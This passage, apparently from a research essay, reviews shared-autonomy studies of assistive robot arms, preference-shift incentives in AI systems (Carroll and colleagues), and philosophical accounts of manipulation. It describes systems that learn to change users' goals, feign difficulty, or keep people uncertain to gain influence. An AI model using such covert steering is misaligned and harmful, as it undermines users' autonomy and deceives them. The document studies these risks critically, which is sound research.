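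The students' preferences mostly matched how long the tasks took, with a correlation of 0.66. When the task was easy and the robot's guess was right, opinions were split, and some people accepted slightly slower help because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's aggressive movements without realising that they weren't in control, so a high rating for control doesn't always mean that the person had it.

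Collier and colleagues measured the conflict between performance and the sense of agency more directly. They compared people's ratings of agency with the length of the arm's path to an object and found a correlation of 0.52, so the more people felt they were causing the movement, the longer the path tended to be. But in some trials where the robot had a large share of control, the path was nearly as short as possible and people still rated their agency above the middle of the scale.

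When participants could set the robot's share of control with a dial, they used an average share of about 0.5 in 54% of trials, close to 1 in about 20%, and 0 in fewer than 5%. This suggests few people wanted to do without help. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two thirds of trials people didn't change the setting while they worked. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position may have biased the results, so equal control may have been popular partly because it was the default.

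### People who need the arm

Most of these participants had no disability, and Collier and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to people who do. They describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2011) in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm for three weeks, under either manual or autonomous control. The autonomous mode took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In a feeding study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020), people with mobility impairments also tended to prefer options that took more effort but gave them more control.

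*Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) discusses similar findings and adds that users' satisfaction barely depended on how well the task went when they controlled the robot themselves, but was highly sensitive to errors when the robot worked autonomously. The paper attributes this to people's need both to act for themselves and to succeed at difficult things. A disability can leave them fewer ways to do either, and manual control restores some of these. People may also find their own mistakes easier to understand than the robot's. On either explanation, a steering robot would need to be right more often than its user just to keep the user equally satisfied.

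More automation can also make people feel more independent. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a robot that fed eight people with motor impairments. It succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, and the one failure came when someone accidentally pressed the stop button. Participants rated their independence at 4.5 out of 5 with the robot and 3.25 with their existing feeding arrangements. They rated their comfort at 4.75 and 2.88, respectively. For someone who already depends on others to eat, a robot that does nearly all the work may increase independence, provided it brings the food they want.

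None of these experiments with disabled people tested a robot that tried to change the user's goal. They show what people will give up for control or for help, but not how people would react if a robotic arm they depended on kept steering them to a different cup from the one they wanted.

Recent studies still often rely on participants who aren't the intended users. *Learning Sequential Acquisition Policies for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2023) collected ratings from 49 people without mobility impairments and three with them. The three rated the system slightly lower on practicality and on whether they would use it again, but three people are too few to tell whether the difference is real. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) describes a system meant for people with severe motor disabilities, but people without impairments tested the physical robot. Even simple measures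 of speed may not carry over from one group to the other. In the 2019 feeding study, meal times differed significantly between the eight participants with motor impairments and three without.

A 2025 survey suggests that a person's sense of agency depends heavily on who decides what the robot does. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots. Compared with a robot that the person drives, their statistical model gives the following changes on a five-point scale of agency:

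- The robot acts by itself, as the user has taught it: −0.87
- A hired operator drives the robot: −2.00
- The robot acts by itself, as its manufacturer has programmed it: −1.88

The figure for the manufacturer's robot combines the penalties for autonomy (−0.865) and outside involvement (−1.996) with a correction for having both (+0.980). A robot that acts by itself therefore reduces people's agency much less if they have taught it what to do. This supports letting users choose when a robot may steer them, though the survey did not ask about steering.

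Participants also wanted more control as tasks became riskier, for example when a robot prepared a snack for a child with allergies. They wanted to make the choice themselves when safety was at stake, which supporters of steering often treat as the best reason to override a choice. However, they were rating imaginary robots after watching a short video, and all were between 18 and 34. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that a greater sense of control is linked to better health in older adults, so the lack of older participants is a more serious limitation. In Collier and colleagues' study, only about two of the 24 participants were 66 or over.

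### Whose efficiency?

The experiments use the same words for quite different things. This table compares what each one counted as efficient and how people responded.

| Study | People | Measure of efficiency | Most efficient robot | People's response | Deliberate steering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaidis and colleagues | 51, one robot each | Reward assigned to each bottle | Always took the bottle the person had not chosen | Lowest trust | Yes |
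| Pandya and colleagues | 21 | Diamonds collected by person and robot | Always took its nearest diamond | Fewest first-place rankings | Only by the switching robot |
| Javdani and colleagues, grasping | 10 | Time and joystick input | Helped with all likely goals | Less felt control; mixed preferences | No |
| Javdani and colleagues, feeding | 23 | Time | Fully autonomous | Ranked the more assistive shared system above the less assistive one | No, but the autonomous robot ignored the chosen bite |
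| Dragan and Srinivasa | 8 | Time | Aggressive if right on a hard task; timid if wrong | Preferences mostly followed time | No |
| Collier and colleagues | 24 | Length of the arm's path | Larger robot share | Lower sense of agency | No |

In the bottle study, efficiency means how well the robot does, because one bottle is better only according to the robot's reward function. In the diamond game, it means how well the robot and the person do together, so a robot that collected many diamonds while getting in the person's way could raise the total even if the person collected fewer. That may be fair in a warehouse, where both work for the same employer, but an assistive arm has no purposes of its own that could justify making its user worse off.

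Time and path length are better measures of what the person gains, as long as the goal stays the same. If Dragan and Srinivasa ask a student to reach a box, arriving sooner is an improvement. But when a robot changes someone's goal, the times with and without steering are for different tasks. Suppose a robot arm takes 20 seconds to reach the left bottle when it follows the user's goal, and 15 seconds to reach the right bottle when it steers. Steering saves five seconds only if the user would accept either bottle. If they wanted the left one because it holds their medicine, they still have to fetch it.

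Comparing task times can also miss differences in effort. *Cyber Human Interaction* describes disabled users whose tasks took about as long in either mode, although manual control needed more inputs. A person whose hand tires quickly may care more about the extra inputs than about a few seconds, while someone else may enjoy making them.

More trust in a robot is not always better. People should trust a robot that steers well more than one that steers badly, and a high average rating could mean that they trust both. The studies asked people to rate a robot after a few minutes of use, when they had seen few of its mistakes. A more informative study would test whether people rely on the robot when it is right and resist it when it is wrong.

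### A study that could settle it

A better experiment would let people who use an assistive arm every day choose their own goals. The options would have to differ in ways that matter to them. For example, one cup might be too heavy for the arm to hold steadily and sometimes spill. Participants would say beforehand what they wanted and why, and the researchers would measure whether the robot helped them achieve that purpose, as well as the time and effort it took.

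Each person would use four robots: one that only follows, one that follows but says when it expects a problem, one that steers by moving, and one that steers only people who seem willing. Everyone should receive the same warning that a robot may disagree with them. The robots should be wrong in a known share of trials, perhaps 5% in some weeks and 20% in others. Dragan and Srinivasa's results suggest that the best kind of help could change within that range of error rates.

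The researchers should also vary whether the robot shows what it is trying to do. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024), a robot displayed the probability it gave to each goal. When they could see these probabilities, 25 online participants were more willing to leave the robot in control, and ten in-person participants gave it fewer joystick inputs. As in the study by Belsare and colleagues, the researchers had assigned everyone's goal, so the results can't show whether a display protects people's choices. If a robot steers people, a display could help them notice that the robot disagrees with them, or persuade them that the robot must be right.

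Measures of trust should include what people do after the trial period. Researchers could let participants choose which robot to keep, or let them turn steering off and see who does. They should repeat these tests after the robot has made mistakes and over several weeks, since people may respond differently once they learn how it behaves.

Finding enough participants would be hard, but the study would need fewer if each person used every robot. If people's ratings of two robots have a correlation of 0.5, and vary as much as those in the bottle study, about 20 people would be enough to rule out an average difference of half a point. But a bad experience with one robot could affect how someone rates the next, which is why Nikolaidis and colleagues gave each person only one. Researchers could vary the order of the robots and leave time between them.

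The most useful test would compare the robot that steers by moving with the one that states the problem and then follows the person's lead. If people avoid spills equally often with both, the movement has no benefit over a warning. If the moving robot prevents more spills, and people still choose to keep it after it has sometimes been wrong, supporters of steering would have the evidence that these experiments lack.

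## Whether a helping robot can avoid influence at all

To test whether a robot steers people, researchers need to compare it with one that only follows the user's lead, but even that robot may affect what people choose. If a robotic arm lifts light bottles smoothly and struggles with heavy ones, its user has a reason to prefer the light ones before the arm moves. Some researchers conclude that no assistive robot can leave its user's goals completely alone. If they are right, people who favor deference can aim only to reduce a robot's influence.

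### Help changes what each goal costs

In an invented example, a person can pursue goal A, which is worth 10 to them, or goal B, which is worth 9. Either one takes 4 units of effort, so the net value is 6 for A and 5 for B. A robot can reduce the effort.

| Robot's help | Effort for A | Effort for B | A minus effort | B minus effort | Person picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | A |
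| More help with B | 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 | B |
| Equal help | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | A |

When the robot helps more with B, the person switches to B, although nobody has deceived or pushed them and both goals are worth what they were before. They end up with 8 units, whereas equal help would have preserved their first choice but left them with only 7.

Whether the switch is objectionable depends on why A received less help. A may involve a bottle at the edge of the arm's reach, so that the robot cannot reduce the effort below 3. The person is then choosing sensibly among the options they have, and holding back help with B would make them worse off by their own standards. But if the robot could have cut the effort for A to 1 as well, A would have left 9 and B only 8, and the person would have kept A. A robot that stops at 3 because its designer favours B has steered the person to an outcome worth one unit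 less to them, even though they are still better off than with no robot. An observer who saw only the person's choice could not tell which of these had happened.

The example treats effort only as a burden. Someone who is exercising a weak hand or who enjoys clearing the table may lose part of what they value in the task when the robot does it.

Useful help always changes a person's situation, as the impossibility argument holds, but it doesn't always change their goal. Here the person switches to B only if the robot reduces the effort for B by over one unit more than it reduces the effort for A. A smaller difference affects how well they do but not which goal they choose. However, the robot can't see how much the person prefers A to B, and people who are nearly undecided are the easiest to influence by accident because a slight imbalance is enough to switch their goal. Even equal help can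 lead to a goal that nobody would otherwise have pursued, since something worth 3 does not justify an effort of 4 but does justify an effort of 2.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue more broadly that systems which structure people's interactions are "never neutral." They draw on research suggesting that people often form preferences while choosing, instead of consulting a fixed list. For example, people tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak. A person who takes the bottle on the right because the arm made it easier might want that bottle first the next day, even if both were then equally easy to take.

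Asking people what they want can still influence their choice. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, so "Shall I get the left bottle?" and "Which bottle?" might get different answers. Most of the research Kanwal and Tran review concerns other kinds of choice, so it makes such influence from a robot arm plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

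### Choosing candy in front of a robot

*Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea more directly, in an experiment on robots that act before being asked. Participants sat across a table from a robot arm, with three bins of unfamiliar candy between them. They pressed a button to choose a bin, and the arm handed them that bin. They could keep the candy they took, so the choice had some value to them.

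Asking people beforehand what they wanted might have changed their preferences, so the researchers used a non-wearable eye tracker to estimate those preferences from where people looked. They also advertised the experiment as a "handover game" to draw attention away from the arm's early movements. After a practice trial and a trial in which the arm waited for the button, each of the 99 participants had one test trial. For a third of them, before they could choose, the arm moved toward the bin they seemed to prefer. For another third it moved toward the bin they seemed to like least, and for the rest it stayed still.

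The arm's movements did not significantly change which bin people chose. When the arm moved toward the predicted favourite, 42% of people took that bin, compared with 33% when it stayed still. With 33 people in each group, the standard error of that nine-point difference is about 12 points, so only a difference of roughly 24 points or more would have been significant. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate influence.

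The gaze estimate was also poor. It picked the right bin 44% of the time in the earlier trial, compared with 33% for guessing, and did no better than guessing among people whose arm stayed still in the test trial. The researchers therefore had little idea what many participants would have chosen otherwise.

The arm appeared to make people reconsider. After it moved toward the least-favoured bin, their gaze temporarily became a much worse predictor of their eventual choice. One participant reported abandoning the bin they had originally wanted because the robot seemed to want them to take the middle one. Another briefly considered switching but didn't, partly because keeping their choice would make the robot's job easier. A third said they would have taken the nearest box if they had wanted the robot to work less. The last two considered the robot's effort as well as their own, which a designer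 would miss by calculating only the user's effort.

Some people changed their goal even though the arm made no early movement, because the robot's presence gave them something more interesting to do than choose candy. One chose candy from different positions to test whether the arm could reach them, and another wanted to see it pick up each box. Newman and colleagues suggest that this behavior may be why gaze stopped predicting people's choices.

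### Learning how the assistance behaves

People may also change how they use the controls once a robot starts helping, which makes their goals harder to infer. Most shared-autonomy software is designed on the assumption that people's control behavior stays the same. Aronson and Short tested that assumption in two studies in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024).

In one, 24 people used arrow keys to pop moving bubbles with a ball that could cross the screen in under a second. Each person played with direct control, with an equal blend of their commands and the software's, and with the software in full control. In the last case, the keys affected only the software's estimate of which bubble they wanted. People popped more bubbles as the level of help rose. They also described different ways of playing:

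| Strategy mentioned | Direct control | Equal blend | Software in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Aiming for clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Giving very little input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

People's recorded key presses differed significantly between all three settings, so their behaviour changed, not just their descriptions of it. Everyone still wanted a high score, so only their means of getting one changed. But software that treats every key press as a sign of which bubble someone wants will misinterpret a person who presses keys at random or heads for a cluster with no particular bubble in mind.

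In the other study, the "assistance" worked against people. In a public walkway, 30 passers-by, almost all of them students, tried to grasp one of two cups of candy with a robot arm while software pulled the arm toward three points where there were no cups. When control was split equally between person and software, they succeeded in 42 of their first 120 attempts. Aronson and Short then made the task easier for the 16 people who had succeeded at most once, giving them 80% of the control and a slower arm, and these participants grasped a cup in 61 of 64 attempts. The five most successful people got only 20% of the control and a faster arm, and still succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts. Success rose slightly with practice, and some people learned to hover over a cup at a position where the arm stayed fairly steady.

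This is good evidence that people can keep their goal while a robot pulls them elsewhere. But the participants had no reason to give in, because the robot pulled them toward empty parts of the table. If there had been a third cup at one of those points, some people might have taken it. In addition, nearly two thirds of the first attempts failed.

### When satisfying people rewards changing them

The robots in these experiments had no plan to change anyone's goal. A robot could acquire one simply by maximising how satisfied people are. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with an extension of the Markov decision process, the standard model for planning a sequence of actions. The ordinary model has one fixed reward function. Theirs gives the person a changeable "cognitive state" θ, which can include preferences,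 beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The robot's action affects both the physical state s and the person's θ:

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, action)

Tian and colleagues' tray robot also planned over a changing θ, but its designers had fixed its target. Here the reward comes from the person, so the robot can raise it by changing how the person judges the result.

Suppose someone clears two bottles every evening and at first wants the left one moved first. The arm is clumsy with the left bottle and good with the right. If it takes the right bottle first, the person gets used to this and wants the right one first the following evening. If it takes the left one or does nothing, they want the left one first the following evening. In this invented example, they rate the robot's actions as follows:

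| What the person wants | Left first | Right first | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left first | 5 | −10 | 0 |
| Right first | −10 | 10 | 0 |

Always taking the left bottle scores 5 every evening, while always taking the right one scores −10 on the first evening and 10 every evening after. Left is better over three evenings, by 15 to 10, but right is better over five, by 30 to 25. A robot that plans five evenings ahead will therefore change the person's mind, because people are easier to satisfy when they want what the arm does well.

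Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions. They prove that a robot maximising satisfaction as it occurs will permanently change the person if the change would raise the long-run average reward above anything achievable without it, provided the robot plans far enough ahead.

Planning over a shorter period only partly solves the problem. It rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves less time for any influence to increase the robot's reward, but it can also leave later harm out of the plan. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that plans one step ahead will show it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Similarly, a robotic arm that jerks toward the nearer bottle may save two seconds today but lead its user to switch it off next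 week.

### Whose wishes should count?

The designer therefore has to decide which of the person's changing wishes the robot should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. Applying four of them to five evenings with the bottles gives:

| Wishes that count | Always left | Always right | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those held each evening (real-time reward) | 25 | 30 | Right |
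| Those held at the end (final reward) | 25 | 50 | Right |
| Those held at the start (initial reward) | 25 | −50 | Left |
| All those the person could come to hold (ParetoUD) | 25 or −50 | −50 or 50 | Nothing |

Final reward favours steering even for a single evening, because the person will approve of the right-hand bottle once they have got used to it. Initial reward avoids this, but it keeps the robot choosing the left-hand bottle even if the person later changes their mind for reasons of their own.

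Designing a system to serve a person's initial wishes can also encourage influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there.

ParetoUD allows only plans that score at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could have. Among those, it picks one that can't be made better under one reward function without becoming worse under another. No mix of left and right evenings qualifies, because someone who wants left first needs at least two left evenings for each right one, while someone who wants right first needs at least as many right evenings as left. The robot therefore helps with neither bottle, even though the person wants help now, because they would object to that help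 if they had preferences that only the robot's steering would give them.

The remaining four answers are to count the wishes the person would have had with an inactive robot, to forbid any departure from those wishes, to look only one step ahead, and to let the designer choose which wishes are correct. The second is a stricter version of the courtesy cost. A robot following any of the first three would take the left bottle here, while one following the fourth might or might not, depending on the designer's choice. But Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight answers either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. They used small constructed examples, which prove that these failures can happen but don't show how often they would.

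They also describe a thought experiment about a robot in *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook together. The person can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups, and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes handling onions can collect more reward. A robot maximising real-time reward might therefore block the plates until a person who prefers delivering soup starts on the onions. A robot maximising initial reward might block the onions so the person doesn't discover that they like handling them. Deferring to someone's old preference can therefore restrict them as much as steering does.

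We can't tell from the mathematics which influence is welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist and a digital trainer that gets a tired woman to exercise. Both people object beforehand and approve afterwards. The researchers give both cases the same numbers, although many people would object to the first system and might welcome the second.

### Influence compared with what?

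Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing a system with an inactive one. At least three other baselines are possible for an assistive robot, and each has its own difficulties.

The broadest comparison is with *no robot*, which captures every effect of having one. But without the arm, a person who can't lift a bottle might have asked a carer or left the table as it was. By this comparison, almost anything they do with the arm counts as influence, including things they had long wanted to do. Someone may also have stopped wanting what was on the top shelf because they couldn't reach it. If the arm revives that wish, it has changed their goal, and few people would object. Kanwal and Tran mention feminist and critical race scholars who similarly refuse to take preferences formed under inequality at face value.

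Comparing an active robot with an inactive one separates the effects of the robot's actions from the effects of its presence. Newman and colleagues' motionless arm shows that this baseline isn't neutral, since some people chose candy to test the arm. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice. Stopping can itself affect someone, for example when an arm stops while holding a full cup over their lap.

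Giving equal help for every goal can still change which one a person chooses, although it sounds fairer. The result depends on whether "equal" means saving the same amount of effort on each goal or the same proportion. Suppose goal A is worth 10 and takes 4 units of effort, while goal B is worth 13 and takes 8. Subtracting effort from worth gives 6 for A and 5 for B, so the person starts with A. If the robot cuts the effort for each goal by 2 units, they keep A, by 8 to 7. If it halves the effort for each, they switch to B, by 9 to 8.

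The *person's earlier goal* is the easiest baseline to record, because researchers can ask for it, as Nikolaidis and colleagues did with the bottles. But with this baseline, every change of mind counts as influence, even if the person simply noticed a crack in the bottle. The baseline also depends on when researchers ask, because after months with an arm that favours the right bottle, a person's "earlier" goal may already result from the arm's influence.

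For an assistive arm, the most useful definition of equal help may be giving each goal the best help the robot can. A designer can measure this without guessing what the person would have done under different circumstances. If the arm gives its best help with both bottles and the person still switches from one to the other, the difference in help comes from the arm's limits. If the arm holds back on one bottle, the designer should explain why. This comparison would miss an arm that changes people's goals by hovering near a bottle, so a study should also record their earlier goals.

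### Unavoidable and intended influence

Even if a robot cannot avoid some influence on people's goals, that does not justify designing it to steer them on purpose, including toward good goals. Similarly, people sometimes have to block each other in a narrow hallway, but it is still wrong to stand there on purpose to keep someone from getting past.

Carroll and colleagues distinguish influence from an incentive for influence. A robot's policy *influences* a person if the person's reward functions develop differently than they would with an inactive robot. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person. The second definition depends on what the objective rewards, so it applies to the robot that plans five evenings ahead, whatever its designer intended.

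A designer can check for deliberate influence by rerunning the planner with a model of a person who never changes their mind. Tian and colleagues' tray robot, for example, would stop pushing. If the robot's actions stay the same, any influence is a side effect. If they change, the designer has to check whether the original actions were meant to change the person's goals or to avoid changing them, because a robot with a courtesy cost also predicts people's reactions to avoid changing their goals.

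Removing influence from the robot's model would take away one reason to steer people, but it would not prevent side effects. Those still matter, and a designer who knows that the arm neglects the left bottle is responsible for leaving it that way.

An alternative is to keep influence in the model and penalise it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users of a content recommender. They rewarded the system for choosing items that users would value under their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. For each set of preferences, the table shows the total value of what users chose.

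| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead moved users toward preferences that were easy to satisfy, and what it then gave them was worth nothing by their original standards. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement, which measures value by users' current preferences, by about 30%, a loss the paper describes as slight. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained the system on a model learned from records of users' choices, without access to the true rules for how preferences changed. But they had designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from influencing users, and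 no real users took part.

The same method would stop the robot from steering in the bottle example. If the person's wishes each evening, their initial wishes, and the wishes they would have had with an inactive robot all get equal weight, always taking the left bottle scores 25 + 25 + 25 = 75, and always taking the right one scores 30 − 50 − 50 = −70. But if the designer recorded the "initial" wishes after the person had already got used to the right bottle, that term would favour continuing to take the right bottle.

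## When steering becomes manipulation

A robot that points out a crack in the left bottle may change its user's goal, but it hasn't manipulated them. Influence is manipulation only if something is wrong with how it works, whichever bottle the person ends up with. Philosophers agree about obvious cases, such as swindling someone with a lie, but disagree about what those cases have in common. Much of what a steering robot does falls among the disputed cases.

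### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. It contrasts this with persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives, and with coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one. Unlike someone who gives in to a threat, a person who falls for manipulation does not know why they acted.

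Susser and colleagues imagine a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In their view, friends who openly tempt this person with martinis are not manipulating them, because the person can see what the friends are doing and resist. Other friends know that the person worries about gaining weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them, without revealing their plan. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though the person agrees that they shouldn't drink.

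An influence can be open even if people don't know exactly how it works. Smokers can guess roughly why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print the pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the public would have good reason to feel manipulated.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting the levers of a machine. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. People should attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, want most what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from what the *influencer* considers its ideal setting. Noggle models this on lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes. So a sincere influencer never manipulates, however wrong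 they are. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not a manipulator in this sense, though Noggle thinks he may be worse than one. In the more recent *Manipulation*, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes.

The philosopher Michael Klenk gave a third account in 2022, which treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness. The manipulator wants a certain effect, and helping the other person see the reasons they have isn't why the manipulator chooses a particular method. The manipulator will offer good reasons if they work, but will use flattery just as readily.

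### Four things an arm might do

Suppose a user wants the left bottle, but the robot rates the right one higher because the left is too heavy for its arm to hold steadily. The robot could let its arm drift to the right. It could say that the left bottle is too heavy. It could pretend to struggle by trembling and slowing down as it nears the left bottle. Or it could say that it would be sad if the user didn't take its advice. The table applies each account to these four responses, treating the designer as the influencer.

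| What the arm does | Susser and colleagues | Noggle (1996) | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts right | Manipulation if the user doesn't realise it is deliberate | Not manipulation if the designer sincerely thinks the right bottle is better and doesn't mean to mislead | Manipulation if the designer chose drifting only because it works |
| Gives the reason | Not manipulation unless it hides its purpose | Not manipulation if the designer thinks the reason is true and relevant | Not manipulation if the designer chose it to help the user judge |
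| Pretends to struggle | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Appeals to affection | Manipulation only if the user doesn't see through it | Manipulation if the designer thinks the user's pity would be out of place | Manipulation |

The accounts disagree most about the drifting arm. If a user thinks the arm only obeys the joystick, the influence is hidden, and they may blame the drift on their own shaky hand and settle for the right bottle. A user who knows that the arm pulls toward bottles it rates higher can feel the pull and push back. If they are too weak to do so, the pull would be closer to coercion under Susser and colleagues' account.

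On Noggle's early account, the same drift can be manipulation in one product and not in another. A designer who honestly believes that the left bottle will slip is trying to move the user toward the desire the user should have, which Noggle calls "non-rational counselling". A manufacturer that earns money from the drink on the right, and thinks the user has no reason to prefer it, would be manipulating people even if its software were identical. Klenk's account is less favorable to the honest designer, because a sideways pull gives the user no information about weight.

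Giving a reason is the safest of the four, but the calorie articles show that a true statement can still manipulate. If the arm mentions the left bottle's weight only when the manufacturer wants to sell the one on the right, the user hears a fact without knowing that it is meant to promote the other bottle.

All three accounts condemn the struggle if it is pure pretence, but exaggeration is harder to classify. If the arm would drop the bottle, an exaggerated tremble gives the user a false belief about what the arm is doing now but a true one about what would happen next. Tian and colleagues' teaching robot used exaggeration similarly.

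The appeal to affection raises the question of whether manipulation has to be hidden. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and on Gretel's turn Hansel sulks so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve. Gretel can see that he is sulking. Susser and colleagues would say that she has either given in to pressure she couldn't resist or acted on a bad reason, and that neither is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises this as a problem for their view, since people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulation, and these are hard to miss. With a robot, it also matters whether the user believes it can be sad. If they do, and the designer knows that it can't, the appeal is a deception on every account. If they know it is a machine and still can't bear to disappoint it, there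 is nothing wrong with the appeal on the hidden-influence account.

Susser and colleagues, like Noggle, make manipulation depend on someone's intention, which is hard to apply when software learns its own behaviour. Suppose a designer rewards an arm whenever the user switches to the bottle it rates higher, and the arm learns by trial and error that trembling gets the user to switch, though nobody decided to fake a struggle. On these accounts, the trembling might become manipulation only when someone at the company notices it and leaves it in. On Klenk's account, the designer could be criticised from the start for rewarding the switch without caring how the arm brought it about.

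### Good outcomes and prior consent

The trembling arm may have saved the user from a spill. That may affect whether the act was justified, but it doesn't change whether the act was manipulation under any of these accounts. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulating a kidnapper to save the victim might be right, but they still count it as manipulation, with a real harm that the benefits must outweigh.

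Many everyday cases of manipulation seem mild, but even a mild trick can do harm when it is repeated. Greenspan takes an example from Mark Twain, in which Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends pay him for a turn. Nobody is much worse off, and a robotic arm that feigned difficulty once to prevent a spill would be easy to forgive. But if the arm did this every day, a user who relies on its movements to learn what it can lift would, after a month, have a false picture of what they can do with it.

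*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons to think manipulation is wrong: it fails to respect a person's autonomy, and it replaces the choice of someone who probably knows their own situation with the choice of an outsider who probably doesn't. If the robot really does know more about the bottle, the second objection is much weaker, but the first still applies even if the outcome is good.

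Prior consent can change whether steering counts as manipulation. A user who keeps spilling drinks might tell the robotic arm's technician, "If I go for a heavy bottle, make it feel difficult." If the arm then trembles, it may still mislead them at that moment, but they know that the arm does this and why, so they can work out what is happening. Noggle's account also supports this arrangement. He says that a psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs is doing therapy. The designer likewise knows from the user's request what the user thinks they have reason to do.

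Consent covers only what the person understood. Someone who agrees to a robot's tremble near heavy bottles hasn't thereby agreed to one near sugary drinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, so a robot can't make its steering acceptable by charming its user into permitting it.

### How influence wears off

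People who meet the same robot many times may see through its influence even if nobody explains it to them. Sagheb and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that used an established method for influencing drivers. The method treats each encounter as a game in which the car moves first and the person chooses the best response. Their reward for the car was:

r = −(speed of the person's car) − 10 × (1 if the cars collide, otherwise 0)

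The car's objective therefore rewarded slowing the person down, for example by merging in front of them. The people earned points for making progress, so their interests conflicted with this objective.

Forty-five people took part online and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each had 12 encounters on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. The online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Overall, they passed significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first, although not at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The drivers were getting significantly further along the road by the end in all three settings. They had practised without the robot car until they scored at an expert level, so they had probably learned about the robot car's behaviour and not just how to drive.

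Sagheb and colleagues argue that the influence faded because the car assumed that people always respond in the same way. Their own framework adds two changing quantities to the robot's model of the person:

next z = g_s(situation, both agents' actions, z, φ)

next φ = g_l(situation, both agents' actions, φ)

Here z is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and φ is the rule for how that strategy changes. The older method treats φ as fixed. A robot that predicts changes in φ can avoid actions that work now but teach the person to resist later.

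One of their simulated drivers shows the difference. This driver responds to the car at first, but becomes more assertive once the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. Suppose, for simplicity, that the driver slows down for every merge until then and for none afterwards, and that there are no crashes. A car that merges every time slows the driver four times and then never again. A car that merges every other time stays just below the threshold, at three in six, so it keeps its influence and slows the driver 15 times in 30 encounters.

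Another simulation is closer to the case of the two bottles. A robot arm and a simulated person repeatedly reached for objects on a shared table, and the researchers counted how often the person chose the object nearest the robot. Over 100 encounters with each of 50 simulated people, they chose that object significantly more often when the robot used the new framework than when it used a method that learned people's strategies but ignored long-term changes in how they responded. The test included no real people, so it doesn't show that an arm can keep someone choosing its preferred bottle for months.

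### Keeping people guessing

The drone experiment took a more troubling route to lasting influence. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone crossed their path. The researchers rewarded the drone for crossing quickly without a collision, so it did better when the person stopped to let it pass. A simplified version of the new framework added another reward:

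total reward = reward for crossing + λ × H(φ)

In this experiment, φ is the person's belief about what the drone is trying to do, H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. If a person thinks the drone is equally likely to be cautious or aggressive, the entropy is 1 bit. If they are 90% sure it is cautious, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. With λ = 2, the drone's reward would be about 1.06 higher if the person were completely unsure than if they were 90% sure. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way while the person was still some distance away and giving way only when they were very close.

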